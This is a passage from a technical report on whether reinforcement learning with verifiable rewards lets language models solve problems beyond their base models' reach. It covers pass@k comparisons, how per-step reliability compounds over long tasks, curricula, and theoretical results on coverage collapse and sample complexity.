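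But the two methods gave the model different information. Fine-tuning shows the model a complete solution, including steps it would hardly ever have taken by itself, while an outcome reward indicates only whether the model's own attempt worked. The comparison does show that the base models could learn to solve many more problems. Mayilvahanan and colleagues similarly conclude from their results that the obstacle may be finding good solutions to reward, not the base model's capacity to learn them. If so, a better search could raise the limit on what the model learns.

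### A case where the trained model stayed ahead

*AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, November 2026) reports a result that doesn't fit the usual pattern. Its models translate a description of a programming problem into a formal specification in the proof language Lean. The specification defines precisely which outputs are correct for every valid input. The team fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on 19,500 examples before starting reinforcement learning, so the fine-tuned model is the base model in this comparison.

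On 300 test problems, the fine-tuned model solved 18.7% with one attempt and 85.7% with 256. After reinforcement learning, it solved 65.7% with one attempt and 88.2% with eight, more than it had solved with 256 attempts before. With 256 attempts, it solved 33 problems only after reinforcement learning and one only before. The trained model therefore solved 96.3% with 256 attempts, nearly 11 points more than the fine-tuned model, whereas in many earlier comparisons the model without reinforcement learning had already overtaken the trained one by that number of attempts.

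Several features of the training could explain the difference. The reward gave partial credit. An output that compiled but failed the tests earned 0.2, one that passed the tests but had certain later faults could earn 0.4, and a fully acceptable one usually earned 1. For this task, 37% of groups had no fully successful rollout, and the model would have learned nothing from them under an all-or-nothing reward. With partial credit, 88% of those groups had differences in reward that it could learn from. The model also practised repairing its own failed attempts using error messages. Finally, the training made a single pass over 8,579 problems, whereas the experiment described earlier, in which coverage fell, made about 29 passes over 2,000 problems.

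The evidence from the 33 new problems is limited in three ways. First, failing 256 times in a row is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 1.2%, so the fine-tuned model might have solved many of them with a few thousand attempts. Second, the fine-tuned model was still improving as its training data grew, so fine-tuning could have supplied a better starting point. Third, language models judged outputs in both training and the test, so a model could learn what those judges accept. Two of the paper's authors reviewed 100 accepted outputs and judged 90 to be correct.

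The last worry can't explain the whole gain, because the single-attempt score also rose from 57.3% to 91.9% on Verina, a separate benchmark that compares specifications with human-written references. Wang and colleagues have therefore shown that reinforcement learning can widen practical support at 256 attempts, and that accuracy can rise without a loss of coverage. Their experiment doesn't separate the effect of partial credit from the effects of the task, the repair practice or the size of the model. Wen and colleagues mention an earlier case in which a reasoning model kept its lead over its base model up to 1,024 attempts, particularly on recent programming problems where guessing is hard.

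### Reading a pass@k curve

When a base model matches the trained model at $k=1{,}024$, its success rate on many of the problems in question must be at least about one in a thousand. For those problems, reinforcement learning has made a rare success common, and in practical terms it has not created the ability from nothing. When the base model overtakes the trained model at larger $k$, training has also lost some successes that a user with a large sampling budget and a reliable checker could have used.

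A trained model can solve problems that the base model never could, even when its curve crosses below the base model's. In one comparison by Wu and colleagues, each model solved 12 questions, but only 10 were the same, so the trained model had gained two and lost two. A researcher looking for new abilities therefore has to compare the problems one by one and then sample the base model again on the apparent gains.

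A gap that never closes is equally hard to interpret. It may come from problems the base model can't solve at all, or from problems it solves once in ten thousand attempts. Sometimes the sampler causes the gap. Top-p sampling at 0.95 draws only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. A solution that needs any other token will never appear, however many samples researchers draw, even if the model gives that token a probability of several per cent.

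The curve also can't show whether a model reached its answers by a method or by chance. To find out, researchers must either read the outputs by hand, as Yue and colleagues did, or build tasks for which they know exactly which skills the base model has learned. All these comparisons need a base model that succeeds often enough to measure. That is realistic for a competition problem with a solution of a page or two, but much less so for a task with hundreds of steps, where one mistake can spoil the result.

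## The arithmetic of tasks with many steps

An early objection to the results Yue and colleagues published in April 2025 was that tasks with many steps could behave quite differently from the ones they had tested. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, all of which must be right, and a base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts. Nobody is likely to see that success, even though the model can perform every step. Reinforcement learning that made the steps reliable would, for practical purposes, create the ability to complete the task.

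### How step reliability multiplies

If a model gets each of $n$ steps right with probability $p$, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the result, then

$$P(\text{success})=p^n$$

| Reliability per step ($p$) | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1% | about 1 in a million | about 1 in $10^{15}$ |
| 0.9 | 59.0% | 12.2% | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 95.1% | 81.8% | 60.5% |

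At 50 steps, going from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the success rate from about 0.5% to 60%, though a test of single steps would show a rise of only nine points. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the length of task that a model can complete with success rate $s$:

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a success rate of 50%, that length is about 7 steps when $p$ is 0.9, 69 when it is 0.99 and 693 when it is 0.999. The improvement from 0.99 to 0.999 would barely change scores on a benchmark of short questions.

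Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 less than doubles the reliability of each step, but it makes success on the 20-step task about 127,000 times as likely. This is sharpening at each step, but it widens practical support for the whole task, because 1,024 attempts by the base model would have only a 0.1% chance of including a success. The base model would need about 727,000 attempts for an even chance of one.

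This is consistent with what Yue and colleagues measured, because their base models could already solve most of the test problems. The base model's initial success rate per step, $p$, also matters. With $p=0.9$, it completes a 50-step task about once in 194 attempts, so a researcher who drew 256 samples would probably see a success. The same kind of training would then look like sharpening on the whole task as well as on each step.

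### Why training on the long task stalls

Multiplying the success rates of many steps makes the ability hard for researchers to detect and hard for training to reinforce. With eight rollouts per problem and a per-step success rate of $p=0.5$, only about one group in 131,000 contains a success on the 20-step task, and the model learns nothing from the rest. Groups of 64 raise this only to about one in 16,000.

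A process reward would avoid the problem if a reliable judge scored each step. The model gets the first step right half the time, so more than 99% of groups would contain both right and wrong first steps. Some methods replace the judge by finishing the task several times from a given point and counting the successes. They would learn almost nothing on this task, because even after a correct first step, the model gets the other 19 steps all right only about once in 524,000 tries.

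Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, ran into this difficulty with a small model that never solved a path-finding puzzle. A method that scored each step by completing the solution from that point gave no signal because none of the completions succeeded.

### Starting with short tasks

Suppose the model first practises three-step tasks. It succeeds on 12.5% of attempts, and about two-thirds of groups contain at least one success.

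The reward still depends only on the final result, but it carries information about the steps. A rollout with a correct first step succeeds 25% of the time, while one with a wrong first step never does. The average reward is 0.125, so rollouts with a correct first step average 0.125 more than that and those with a wrong one 0.125 less. A single group's update may penalise a correct first step, for instance because the third step was wrong, but over many groups the updates favour correct steps. On the 20-step task, the difference in average reward between correct and wrong first steps is about 131,000 times smaller.

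If this practice raises $p$ to 0.9, the model will complete 73% of the three-step tasks and 12% of the 20-step ones. The 20-step tasks will then be about as easy to learn from as the three-step ones were at the start, with at least one success in roughly 65% of groups, so training can continue on them directly. If $p$ then reaches 0.99, the model will complete 12.5% of tasks with about 207 steps.

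The tasks have to get longer partly because GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all succeed. At $p=0.99$, all eight rollouts would succeed in 79% of groups on the three-step task, but in only 20% of groups on the 20-step task. A curriculum, meaning a range or sequence of tasks from easy to hard, keeps supplying a mixture of successes and failures. For a simplified model, *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) proves that long tasks take far less training to learn with a curriculum.

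### When errors depend on one another

The figure of one in a million assumes that errors are independent, and it can be far off if they are not. Suppose half of the base model's attempts begin with a good plan, which makes every later step 90% reliable, and the other half begin with a bad plan, which makes every later step 10% reliable. Each step is still right half the time on average, but the model completes the 20-step task in about 6% of attempts. A few dozen samples would reveal the ability, and training would only have to make the good plan more common.

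What matters is the probability $p_t$ that step $t$ is right when every earlier step was right:

$$P(\text{success})=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p_t$$

Average accuracy can be a poor guide to these probabilities because errors tend to cluster. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs of AI agents, models that act over many steps with tools such as a computer terminal. A step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous one was wrong. If an agent errs 5% of the time after a correct step and 60% of the time after a wrong one, 11% of its steps will be wrong over a long run. Using the corresponding average accuracy as $p$ in $p^n$ gives a 9.5% chance of completing 20 steps without error. The true chance is 36%, because each step in an error-free run follows a correct one and so has only a 5% chance of being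 wrong.

Some of this clustering may reflect hard tasks, on which every step is more likely to fail. Sinha and colleagues tested the effect of earlier errors more directly by altering a model's record of its own answers. The model had to look up numbers in a list and keep a running total. The prompt supplied the list and the order of the look-ups, so the model needed neither knowledge nor a plan. Without written reasoning, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

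Planting wrong totals in the record lowered accuracy at turn 100, and planting more lowered it further. Smaller models also did worse at turn 100 than at the start even when every earlier total was correct, so for them $p_t$ itself fell as the task went on. Larger models largely avoided this decline but still did worse after planted errors.

Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not become more likely to make mistakes after earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may make a model aim for success instead of continuing the pattern in its context. They also point out that these models did not see their reasoning from earlier turns. That alone may explain the result, since removing the earlier record helped the other models. If the training is responsible, reinforcement learning can improve performance on long tasks in a way that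 $p^n$ leaves out, by stopping one mistake from making the next more likely.

### When a few steps carry most of the risk

Real tasks mix routine steps with difficult ones. If a base model gets 45 steps of a 50-step task right 99.9% of the time and the other five right half the time, its success rate on the whole task is about 3%. The task is about as hard as one with only the five difficult steps, and the base model would solve it within a practical sampling budget. The compounding argument is strongest for tasks with many uncertain steps.

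Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that long texts generally have this uneven structure. They suggest that perhaps 5% to 10% of tokens are key tokens, and that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text. They base this on other people's studies and have not measured the two error rates together on one benchmark. Their estimate also concerns tokens in text, so it gives little idea of how many critical decisions a task such as a software project involves.

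Reliability per step also varies between tasks. Suppose it is 0.99 on half of a model's tasks and 0.81 on the other half. The average, 0.9, would suggest a 0.5% success rate at 50 steps, but the actual rate is about 30%, nearly all of it from the easier half. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) used a version of $p^n$ with a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. Ord warned that mixing easy and hard tasks would make success fall more slowly with length than the formula predicts. He dropped the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a new analysis of the time-horizon data.

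### When mistakes are recoverable

Some agents can find and fix their own bugs, as programmers do. Rahman and colleagues found that agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake. The simple formula assumes that a mistake is fatal, which is often true but far from always.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of recovery with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error or irreversibly failed. At each step in its example, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. Without recovery, only about 5% of runs are clean after 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% are clean. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but they show that learning to notice and repair mistakes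 can matter as much as learning to avoid them.

Recovering from failures may become harder on longer tasks. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), among runs that had hit a failure, allowing more retries raised task success from 13.6% to 70.8%. On workloads about sixteen times as large, it raised success only from 5.3% to 27.4%.

Outside help can also correct errors without further training. If a model is right 90% of the time, a majority vote among three independent answers is right at least 97.2% of the time, and voting at every step raises success on the 20-step task from 12% to 57%. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that used voting to solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes over a million moves, without an error. Without correction, even 99.99% reliability per move would give a chance of success below one in $10^{45}$.

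So a base model that almost never completes a long task alone may complete it easily with the right program around it. Whether the ability was "absent" then depends on how much help is allowed. Besides checking answers, the voting system divided the puzzle into single moves. Voting doesn't help a model that is right half the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise.

### When short practice doesn't transfer

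The worked example assumed that a model with 90% reliability on three-step tasks would stay that reliable on 20-step tasks. But longer tasks may need skills that short ones don't, such as keeping track of intermediate results. Motwani and colleagues tested a model that solved 83% of school word problems when given one at a time. When they chained the problems together, the model would have solved 69% of chains of two and 57% of chains of three if it had kept that accuracy on each problem. It actually solved 35% and 20%, and training on single problems barely changed these results.

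We can represent the missing skill with an extra factor for each step beyond the practised length. Suppose practice on three-step tasks raises $p$ to 0.9, but each step after the third also has a 10% chance of failing because the model loses track. Success on the 20-step task is then $0.9^{20}\times0.9^{17}$, or about 2%, compared with 12% in the simpler calculation. Only 15% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success. Training might still work, but tasks of intermediate length would help by letting the model practise keeping track while successes were still common.

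The short tasks also have to require the behaviour that the long task needs. Prakash and Buvanesh's puzzle had ten branches of ten points each, and adding puzzles with five branches of five points eventually let the model solve it. Adding puzzles with only two branches did not, because the model learned to try two branches and stop. Adding puzzles with very short branches did not help either, because the model could solve them by look-up.

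The remaining assumption is that the model can already perform every step. If it gets 19 steps right 99% of the time but takes the twentieth only once in 10,000 attempts, it will complete the task about once in 12,000 attempts. Perfecting the other 19 would improve the rate only to one in 10,000. To make the rare step more common, training needs a shorter task that requires that step and rewards it. If the model never takes the step, practicing the others will not help it complete the task.

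### Does reliability run into a ceiling?

Even if all these conditions hold, $p$ can't rise above 1, so if training only makes occasional steps reliable, its gains must eventually run out. The finished model could combine any steps that the base model sometimes took, but would still fail at every task that needed other steps. That limit might be far above anything the base model could do in practice and still not be very impressive, since a model that can add ten thousand numbers without error has learned no mathematics beyond addition. The objection matters most to anyone who expects reinforcement learning to keep improving models indefinitely.

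But the steps available to the model change during training, because every update changes the model that makes the next attempts. Suppose the base model takes step A in one attempt in a thousand and, once it has taken A, follows it with step B one time in a thousand. It produces the pair about once in a million attempts. If A earns a reward by itself, about 0.8% of groups of eight attempts will contain it, which is enough for a long training run to make it common. Once the model takes A half the time, the pair appears once in 2,000 attempts, and training can start to reward B. Once B is common too, training can do the same for a third step that was equally unlikely after B, although the base model would have produced all three only once in a billion attempts.

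This works only if A is a rewarded intermediate, a partial version of the ability that already earns a reward. Otherwise, training can't reinforce A until the model happens to produce the one-in-a-million pair. The model must also keep trying unusual steps. In many of the repeated-sampling comparisons, training reduced the variety of answers and lost rare successes, so a model may stop taking B before training rewards it.

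Repeated updating can therefore raise the ceiling in principle, but how far depends on what the model learns from each rare success. Rewarding a lucky guess could make that answer more likely for that one problem without giving the model a method for any other. If the answer came from a crude but real method, the same reward could strengthen the method for other problems too. The two successes can have the same probability and earn the same reward, so an experimenter can't tell them apart by arithmetic alone, but can by testing the trained model on problems it has never practised.

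## What mathematical theory says about going beyond the base model

The case for starting with short tasks assumes that rewarding successful attempts strengthens the right steps within them, and that training doesn't destroy useful abilities. Arithmetic isn't enough to check these assumptions, but several groups of theorists have worked out when they hold, using models simple enough, compared with a real language model, that they can follow training mathematically. Their theorems include both limits on what outcome rewards can teach and ways around those limits.

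### The base-model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, calculated how many times a training program must query the answer checker before a model becomes reliable. In their setting, a response is a string of $N$ tokens from a vocabulary of $k$, and each prompt has exactly one correct response. The model scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of fixed features, and training changes only the weights, much like training only the last layer of a language model. The features must be good enough for some choice of weights to score the correct next token above every alternative by at least a margin $\gamma$ whenever the earlier tokens are correct.

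Suppose the base model gives the correct response to a prompt with probability $\alpha$. To raise that probability to $1-\varepsilon$, a policy-gradient method needs roughly this many checks, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

The term $1/\alpha$ is the average number of samples it takes to find one success. If the base model succeeds once in a thousand attempts and the target is 99% reliability, the bracket comes to 1,100. A model that picks tokens at random succeeds with probability $k^{-N}$. With $k = 10$ possible tokens and a response of $N = 20$ tokens, the bracket is about $10^{20}$, and each extra token multiplies it by ten. The bracket therefore stays manageable when the base model's successes are uncommon, but can grow exponentially with the length of the response when the base model does no better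 than chance.

For a collection of prompts, the number of checks needed depends on how rarely the base model succeeds on the hardest prompts it must learn. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu measure this with the likelihood quantile $\mathcal{Q}(\varepsilon)$, roughly the success rate that the base model exceeds on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of prompts. Training can reduce the average error to $\varepsilon$ with about $(1/\mathcal{Q}(\varepsilon)+1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$ checks. Suppose a base model succeeds at least 1% of the time on 95% of prompts and once in $10^{20}$ attempts on the rest. Reducing the error to 10% takes relatively few checks because training can ignore the hardest 5% of prompts, but reducing it to 1% may take about $10^{20}$ checks.

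They also prove a lower bound. Any method that has only the base model and an outcome checker needs about that many checks on at least one task of this kind, so a better algorithm can't remove the barrier in general. But this is a worst-case result. On other tasks, practice with solvable prompts might improve the shared weights enough to help with the rest.

In another worst-case theorem, a base model pre-trained on too few labelled examples may do no better than random guessing on the hardest prompts. With enough examples to rule this out, pre-training alone brings the error close to the target, so reinforcement learning has little to add. Real base models don't look like this worst case. Those that Yue and colleagues tested solved many problems only rarely, but often enough for repeated sampling to find a correct answer.

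Process rewards remove the exponential dependence on length. If a checker can tell after every token whether the response is correct so far, the training program can try different first tokens until one passes, then do the same for the second, and so on. The worst-case number of checks falls from about $(k^N+1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$ to

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(Nk+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

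For the 20-token response, $Nk$ is 200 instead of $10^{20}$. The base model needs only a reasonable chance of producing each correct token when the earlier tokens are correct. The theorem assumes a checker that never makes mistakes, but even carefully prepared step labels contain errors.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also ran a simulation with 128-token responses and 32 kinds of prompt. On four kinds, the base model's chance of success was below one in $10^{12}$. Training with outcome rewards on about four million samples improved success on prompts with better starting chances, but success on those four kinds stayed near zero. Process rewards raised the average success rate on those four.

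Their evidence from a real model is weaker. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B did better than its base version on most problems, but both scored zero on the hardest few. With only 64 answers sampled per problem, a model that scored zero might still succeed a few per cent of the time. Qwen3-8B's training also included distillation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

### Losing the best response while the average improves

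The barrier concerns responses that the base model almost never gives. Training can also make a good response rare when it was common at the start. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure a model's coverage by the average number of attempts it needs to produce a best-scoring response:

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\text{best responses}\mid x)}\right]$$

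Lower values of $\mathcal{C}_\pi$ mean better coverage. In one constructed problem with a single prompt, the base model gives the best response at least one time in six. The model is then trained with REINFORCE, the plain policy-gradient method on which GRPO builds. On the way to an average reward within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum, $\mathcal{C}_\pi$ rises to about $e^{c/\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$, where $c$ is a constant, so the best response becomes exponentially rare even though the average reward keeps increasing. The probability of the best response eventually recovers, but only after a very long plateau.

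Training can make a model lose the best response, which is called coverage collapse. This happens even when training uses the exact gradient, so unlucky sampling is not the cause. A penalty for drifting from the base model doesn't prevent it. The penalty has to be weak for the model to get close to the maximum reward, and a weak penalty lets the model drift far enough to lose the best response.

A small example shows how the average can improve while the best response becomes rarer. Suppose a model has three possible responses, each with its own adjustable score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. REINFORCE changes the score of response $y$ in proportion to

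$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-J\big)$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for that response and $J$ is the average reward. The best response earns 1 and has a 10% probability, a good one earns 0.9 and has 70%, and a bad one earns 0 and has 20%. The average reward is 0.73. The best response beats the average by more than the good one does, but the model gives it much less often. Its score therefore rises by only 0.027, against 0.119 for the good response. The table shows the result of one such update, and of one round of the remedy that Audrey Huang and colleagues propose:

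| Response | Reward | Before training | After one REINFORCE update | After one round of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 10% | 9.7% | 12.4% |
| Good | 0.9 | 70% | 74.1% | 78.5% |
| Bad | 0 | 20% | 16.2% | 9.1% |
| Average reward | | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

In this example the loss is slight and soon reverses. The theorem shows that in a less fortunate case it can be enormous.

The remedy is to reset the reference model repeatedly. Each round uses a strong penalty for moving away from it, so the model moves only a short way. The result then becomes the reference for the next round. If every round reaches its target exactly, the model after $t$ rounds is

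$$\pi_t(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{t\eta\, r(x,y)}$$

where a smaller $\eta$ means a stronger penalty. This is the idealised sharpening formula from earlier in the report, applied in small steps. Each round multiplies a response's weight by a factor that depends only on its reward, so the best response always gains on the others. With $\eta=1$, its share in the example reaches about 95% after 50 rounds.

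Real training only approximates these targets. Audrey Huang and colleagues prove that if the approximation is close enough, then on most prompts the model's chance of giving a best response always stays at least half the base model's. They also show that, for policies linear in fixed features, the number of updates needed by versions of PPO (which GRPO derives from) with resets grows only polynomially as the target gets stricter, while REINFORCE can need exponentially many.

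The theorem is relevant to the pass@k losses in repeated-sampling comparisons because it shows that coverage can fall while average reward rises, even with perfect gradients. But most of those experiments used rewards of 0 and 1, and this mechanism needs at least three levels of reward. When a single prompt has only right and wrong answers, its average reward is the probability of a right answer, so an update that raises one raises the other. In that case, the losses must have another cause, such as the small groups of rollouts that Zhou blames or interference between prompts that share parameters.

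Graded rewards have their own risk: a model can converge on responses that earn most of the credit but not all of it. This doesn't always happen, since partial credit supplied much of the training signal for the models that write Lean specifications, and their coverage improved.

Resets have not eliminated losses in practice either. ProRL reset its reference periodically and still lost more questions than it gained, although its resets may not have met the theorem's conditions. Resets can preserve what the base model could already reach, but they don't remove the base-model barrier, because even a perfect reset procedure has to find good responses before it can strengthen them. In the theorem, the total number of samples grows in proportion to the base model's $\mathcal{C}_\pi$, which is enormous if success on even a few prompts is extremely rare.

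### When success points to the right step

An outcome reward treats every step in a successful attempt alike. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, worked out when this is enough to teach the correct steps. Their model solves a problem in $S$ steps and at each one picks a skill from a fixed menu. Each skill is already perfect, and training changes only how often the model picks it at each position. They define the task-advantage ratio of a choice as

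$$\rho=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{the model makes this choice})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{it makes a different one})}$$

The expected change in the score of that choice is then proportional to

$$P(\text{choice}\mid\text{success})\,\big(1-P(\text{choice})\big)\left(1-\frac{1}{\rho}\right)$$

The first two factors are never negative, so the sign of $\rho$ determines the direction of the change. Training strengthens choices that raise the chance of final success and weakens choices that lower it. Whether a choice belongs to a correct line of reasoning matters only through its effect on that chance.

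Partial correctness helps when each mistake makes success less likely without ruling it out. Suppose every wrong choice halves the chance that the final answer passes. The right choice at any position then doubles the chance of success regardless of the other choices, so $\rho=2$ at every step, however long the chain. Barzilai and colleagues prove that for problems with a constant advantage like this, the number of updates needed grows only as roughly the square of the number of steps.

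The theorem counts updates, not attempts, so it is less encouraging for very long tasks than it sounds. The training program discards failures and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of successes. If the model initially makes each choice correctly half the time, and each mistake halves the chance of success, an attempt at a task with $S$ steps succeeds with probability $0.75^S$. That is about 0.3% for 20 steps, which is workable, but about three in $10^{13}$ for 100 steps. The successes would be informative if the program could find them, but long tasks would still need some easier starting point.

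Parity problems show the opposite difficulty, since successes are plentiful but carry almost no information. In these problems, each switch in a row of $d$ is on or off at random, and the answer depends on whether an odd or even number are on within a hidden subset that stays the same from one problem to the next. The model goes along the row and chooses whether to count or ignore each switch. If it counts exactly the hidden subset, it is always right. With even one wrong choice, it is right only half the time, so getting most of the subset right is no better than guessing.

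With three switches and random choices, the right choice about the first switch leads to success 62.5% of the time: always when the other two choices are also right, which happens a quarter of the time, and half the time otherwise. The wrong choice leads to success 50% of the time, so $\rho=1.25$. In general,

$$\rho=1+\frac{1}{2^{d-1}}$$

With 20 switches, $\rho$ is about 1.000002. Over 99% of groups of eight rollouts would contain both successes and failures, so GRPO would keep updating the model, but the updates would be almost entirely noise. A mixture of right and wrong answers is therefore not enough for learning. Barzilai and colleagues think such cases are unusual for language models, because wrong steps in ordinary reasoning tend to make the right answer less likely. That seems reasonable for a long calculation, but less so for multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, where guesses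 often succeed.

The paper's last example shows how the base model's initial tendencies can determine what it learns. The prompt is either 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the model writes two digits. Writing "1, 1" is correct for both prompts, and writing "2, 2" is correct only when the prompt is 1. Mixed answers are always wrong. The model can't adapt its digits to the prompt, so it should learn to write "1, 1" every time.

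Suppose the model starts by writing 1 with probability $p_0$ at each position. If it writes 1 first, it succeeds with probability $p_0$, because the second digit must also be 1. If it writes 2 first, it succeeds with probability $(1-p_0)/2$. The correct first digit, 1, is therefore more likely to lead to success only when $p_0$ is above one-third. When $p_0$ is 40%, the model succeeds 40% of the time after writing 1 and 30% of the time after writing 2, and training leads to perfect performance. When $p_0$ is 30%, those chances are 30% and 35%, so training favours 2, and the advantage of 2 grows as the model writes it more often. The model ends up writing "2, 2" every time and succeeds on half the prompts.

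This is also a simple example of pass@k inversion with rewards of 0 and 1. Before training, the model that starts at 30% succeeds on 33.5% of single attempts and would solve 99.9% of prompts within 64 attempts. After training, it solves 50% however many attempts it has. It no longer solves the prompt that needs "1, 1", which it originally solved 9% of the time, because both prompts depend on the same parameters and training on the other one reinforced a different habit. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which gives more weight to rarely solved prompts. With large groups, that would lower the threshold in this example from one-third to one-quarter, but a model that started below one-quarter would still learn the wrong habit.

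### Passing progress from easy tasks to hard ones

Shared parameters can also help if practice on easy problems improves the model on harder ones. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for a task in which the model receives a starting state and a list of $L$ moves and has to work out the final state. The model is a one-layer version of the transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. It can already apply any single move, but training has to teach it which move to look up at each step.

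When all tasks are short, outcome rewards are enough. Beyond a critical length, an untrained model is almost certain to look up a wrong move somewhere, and its final answers are close to random. The gradient is then exponentially small in $L$, so training from this starting point makes almost no progress. Supervised fine-tuning on the intermediate states still works for tasks well beyond that length.

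Yu Huang and colleagues then mixed tasks of different lengths, without telling the training program which to use first. The mathematics still produces an order. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the model's probability of taking the right next step and its probability of taking an arbitrary wrong one. Once the model has begun to learn, the learning signal from tasks of length $L$ is proportional to

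$$\Delta^L(1-\Delta)$$

The first factor is close to the chance of completing the whole task correctly, so it is tiny for long tasks until each step is reliable. The second factor shrinks as the model approaches perfection and has less left to learn.

To see how this creates a sequence, suppose for simplicity that $\Delta$ is the same for every length. At $\Delta=0.9$, ten-step tasks supply about 59% as much signal as five-step tasks, so the model is already learning from both. Tasks with 100 steps supply only about 1/22,000 as much as five-step tasks. They become useful when $\Delta$ reaches around 0.99, where the model succeeds at them 37% of the time, but the signal from five-step tasks has by then dropped to about a sixth of its earlier level. With only five-step and 100-step tasks, the model must therefore raise $\Delta$ the rest of the way with a weakening signal. Tasks of intermediate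 length would have taken over before the signal weakened.

The theorems make this precise for a sequence in which each length is $R$ times the one before. If $R$ is very large, the model masters one length and then goes through a long plateau with almost no reward on the next, followed by a rapid rise. If $R$ is a moderate constant, each plateau is shorter by a factor of at least roughly

$$d^{\,C^2/(C+R)}$$

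where $d$ is the number of possible states and $C$ measures how firmly the network knows the single moves. The saving shrinks as the gaps grow. Yu Huang and colleagues call the smooth case a relay, and the ordering that emerges from mixed training an implicit curriculum.

During a plateau, the short tasks continue to strengthen the model's look-up mechanism, even after the model has almost perfected them. The reward on the harder task doesn't noticeably rise until the mechanism is reliable enough. The theorem assumes exact gradients, so training can use even a tiny signal. Real GRPO would get no signal from short tasks once every rollout in a group succeeded, so a plateau that ends in the theory might never end in practice.

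A small simulation with 96 states gave the expected pattern. When trained on one task length at a time, the model learned 5-step tasks but made almost no progress on tasks of 15 or 45 steps. Training on a mixture of 5, 15 and 45 steps let it advance from one length to the next. With a mixture of only 5 and 35 steps, it stayed near zero on the longer tasks.

Yu Huang and colleagues also tested two real language models on multiplying two numbers with the same number of digits. They used GRPO with eight rollouts per problem, rewarded only exactly correct products, and ran 1,000 updates. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on only three-digit or only four-digit numbers, its accuracy passed 90% within 100 updates, and it improved on nearby lengths too. Its accuracy stayed at zero throughout training on only five-digit numbers. The larger Qwen3-4B-Base learned when trained on only four-, only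 five- or only six-digit numbers, and improved somewhat on numbers of up to nine digits.

They then trained each model on a smooth mixture of lengths and on one with larger gaps:

| Model | Smooth mixture (digits) | Mixture with larger gaps (digits) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3, 6, 9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4, 6, 10 | 4, 10, 18 |

With the smooth mixtures, the models began to improve on each length soon after making substantial progress on the one below it, and they reached some accuracy on the longest. With the larger gaps, their accuracy on the next length plateaued for a long time, and their accuracy on the longest never rose above zero.

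The smaller model gives the cleaner comparison because both of its mixtures end at nine digits. For the larger model, the mixture with bigger gaps also includes much harder problems, so its failure on 18 digits might be due more to difficulty than to the gaps. The experiment also doesn't show how rare correct answers were before training, because the tests recorded only one answer per problem. It does show that the same algorithm, reward and number of updates can fail when the training set contains a single task, but make progress on much harder versions when the set includes problems of intermediate difficulty. Both models had presumably seen multiplication during pre-training, so they were learning to apply a familiar kind of procedure to longer problems.

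### How much a curriculum can save

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, estimate the largest saving that a deliberate curriculum could bring. Suppose that learning a hard task directly would take $M^L$ samples, but a curriculum splits it into $L$ stages that take about $M$ samples each. Then

$$\frac{\text{cost of direct training}}{\text{cost of the curriculum}}\approx\frac{M^L}{L\,M}$$

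With six stages and $M=10$, direct training takes a million samples and the curriculum takes 60. The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of stages under direct training, but only linearly under the curriculum.

This formula assumes that every stage takes little training, so the harder part is to show that suitable stages exist. Bu and colleagues model reasoning as a tree in which the base model chooses among about $d$ roughly equally likely branches at each step. Each extra step therefore makes a correct path about $d$ times rarer. Once training has made the model reliable on a shorter path, it has to find only one more correct branch. They prove that reinforcement learning with a curriculum that lengthens paths in this way can reach high accuracy with a polynomial number of samples, whereas direct training needs exponentially many.

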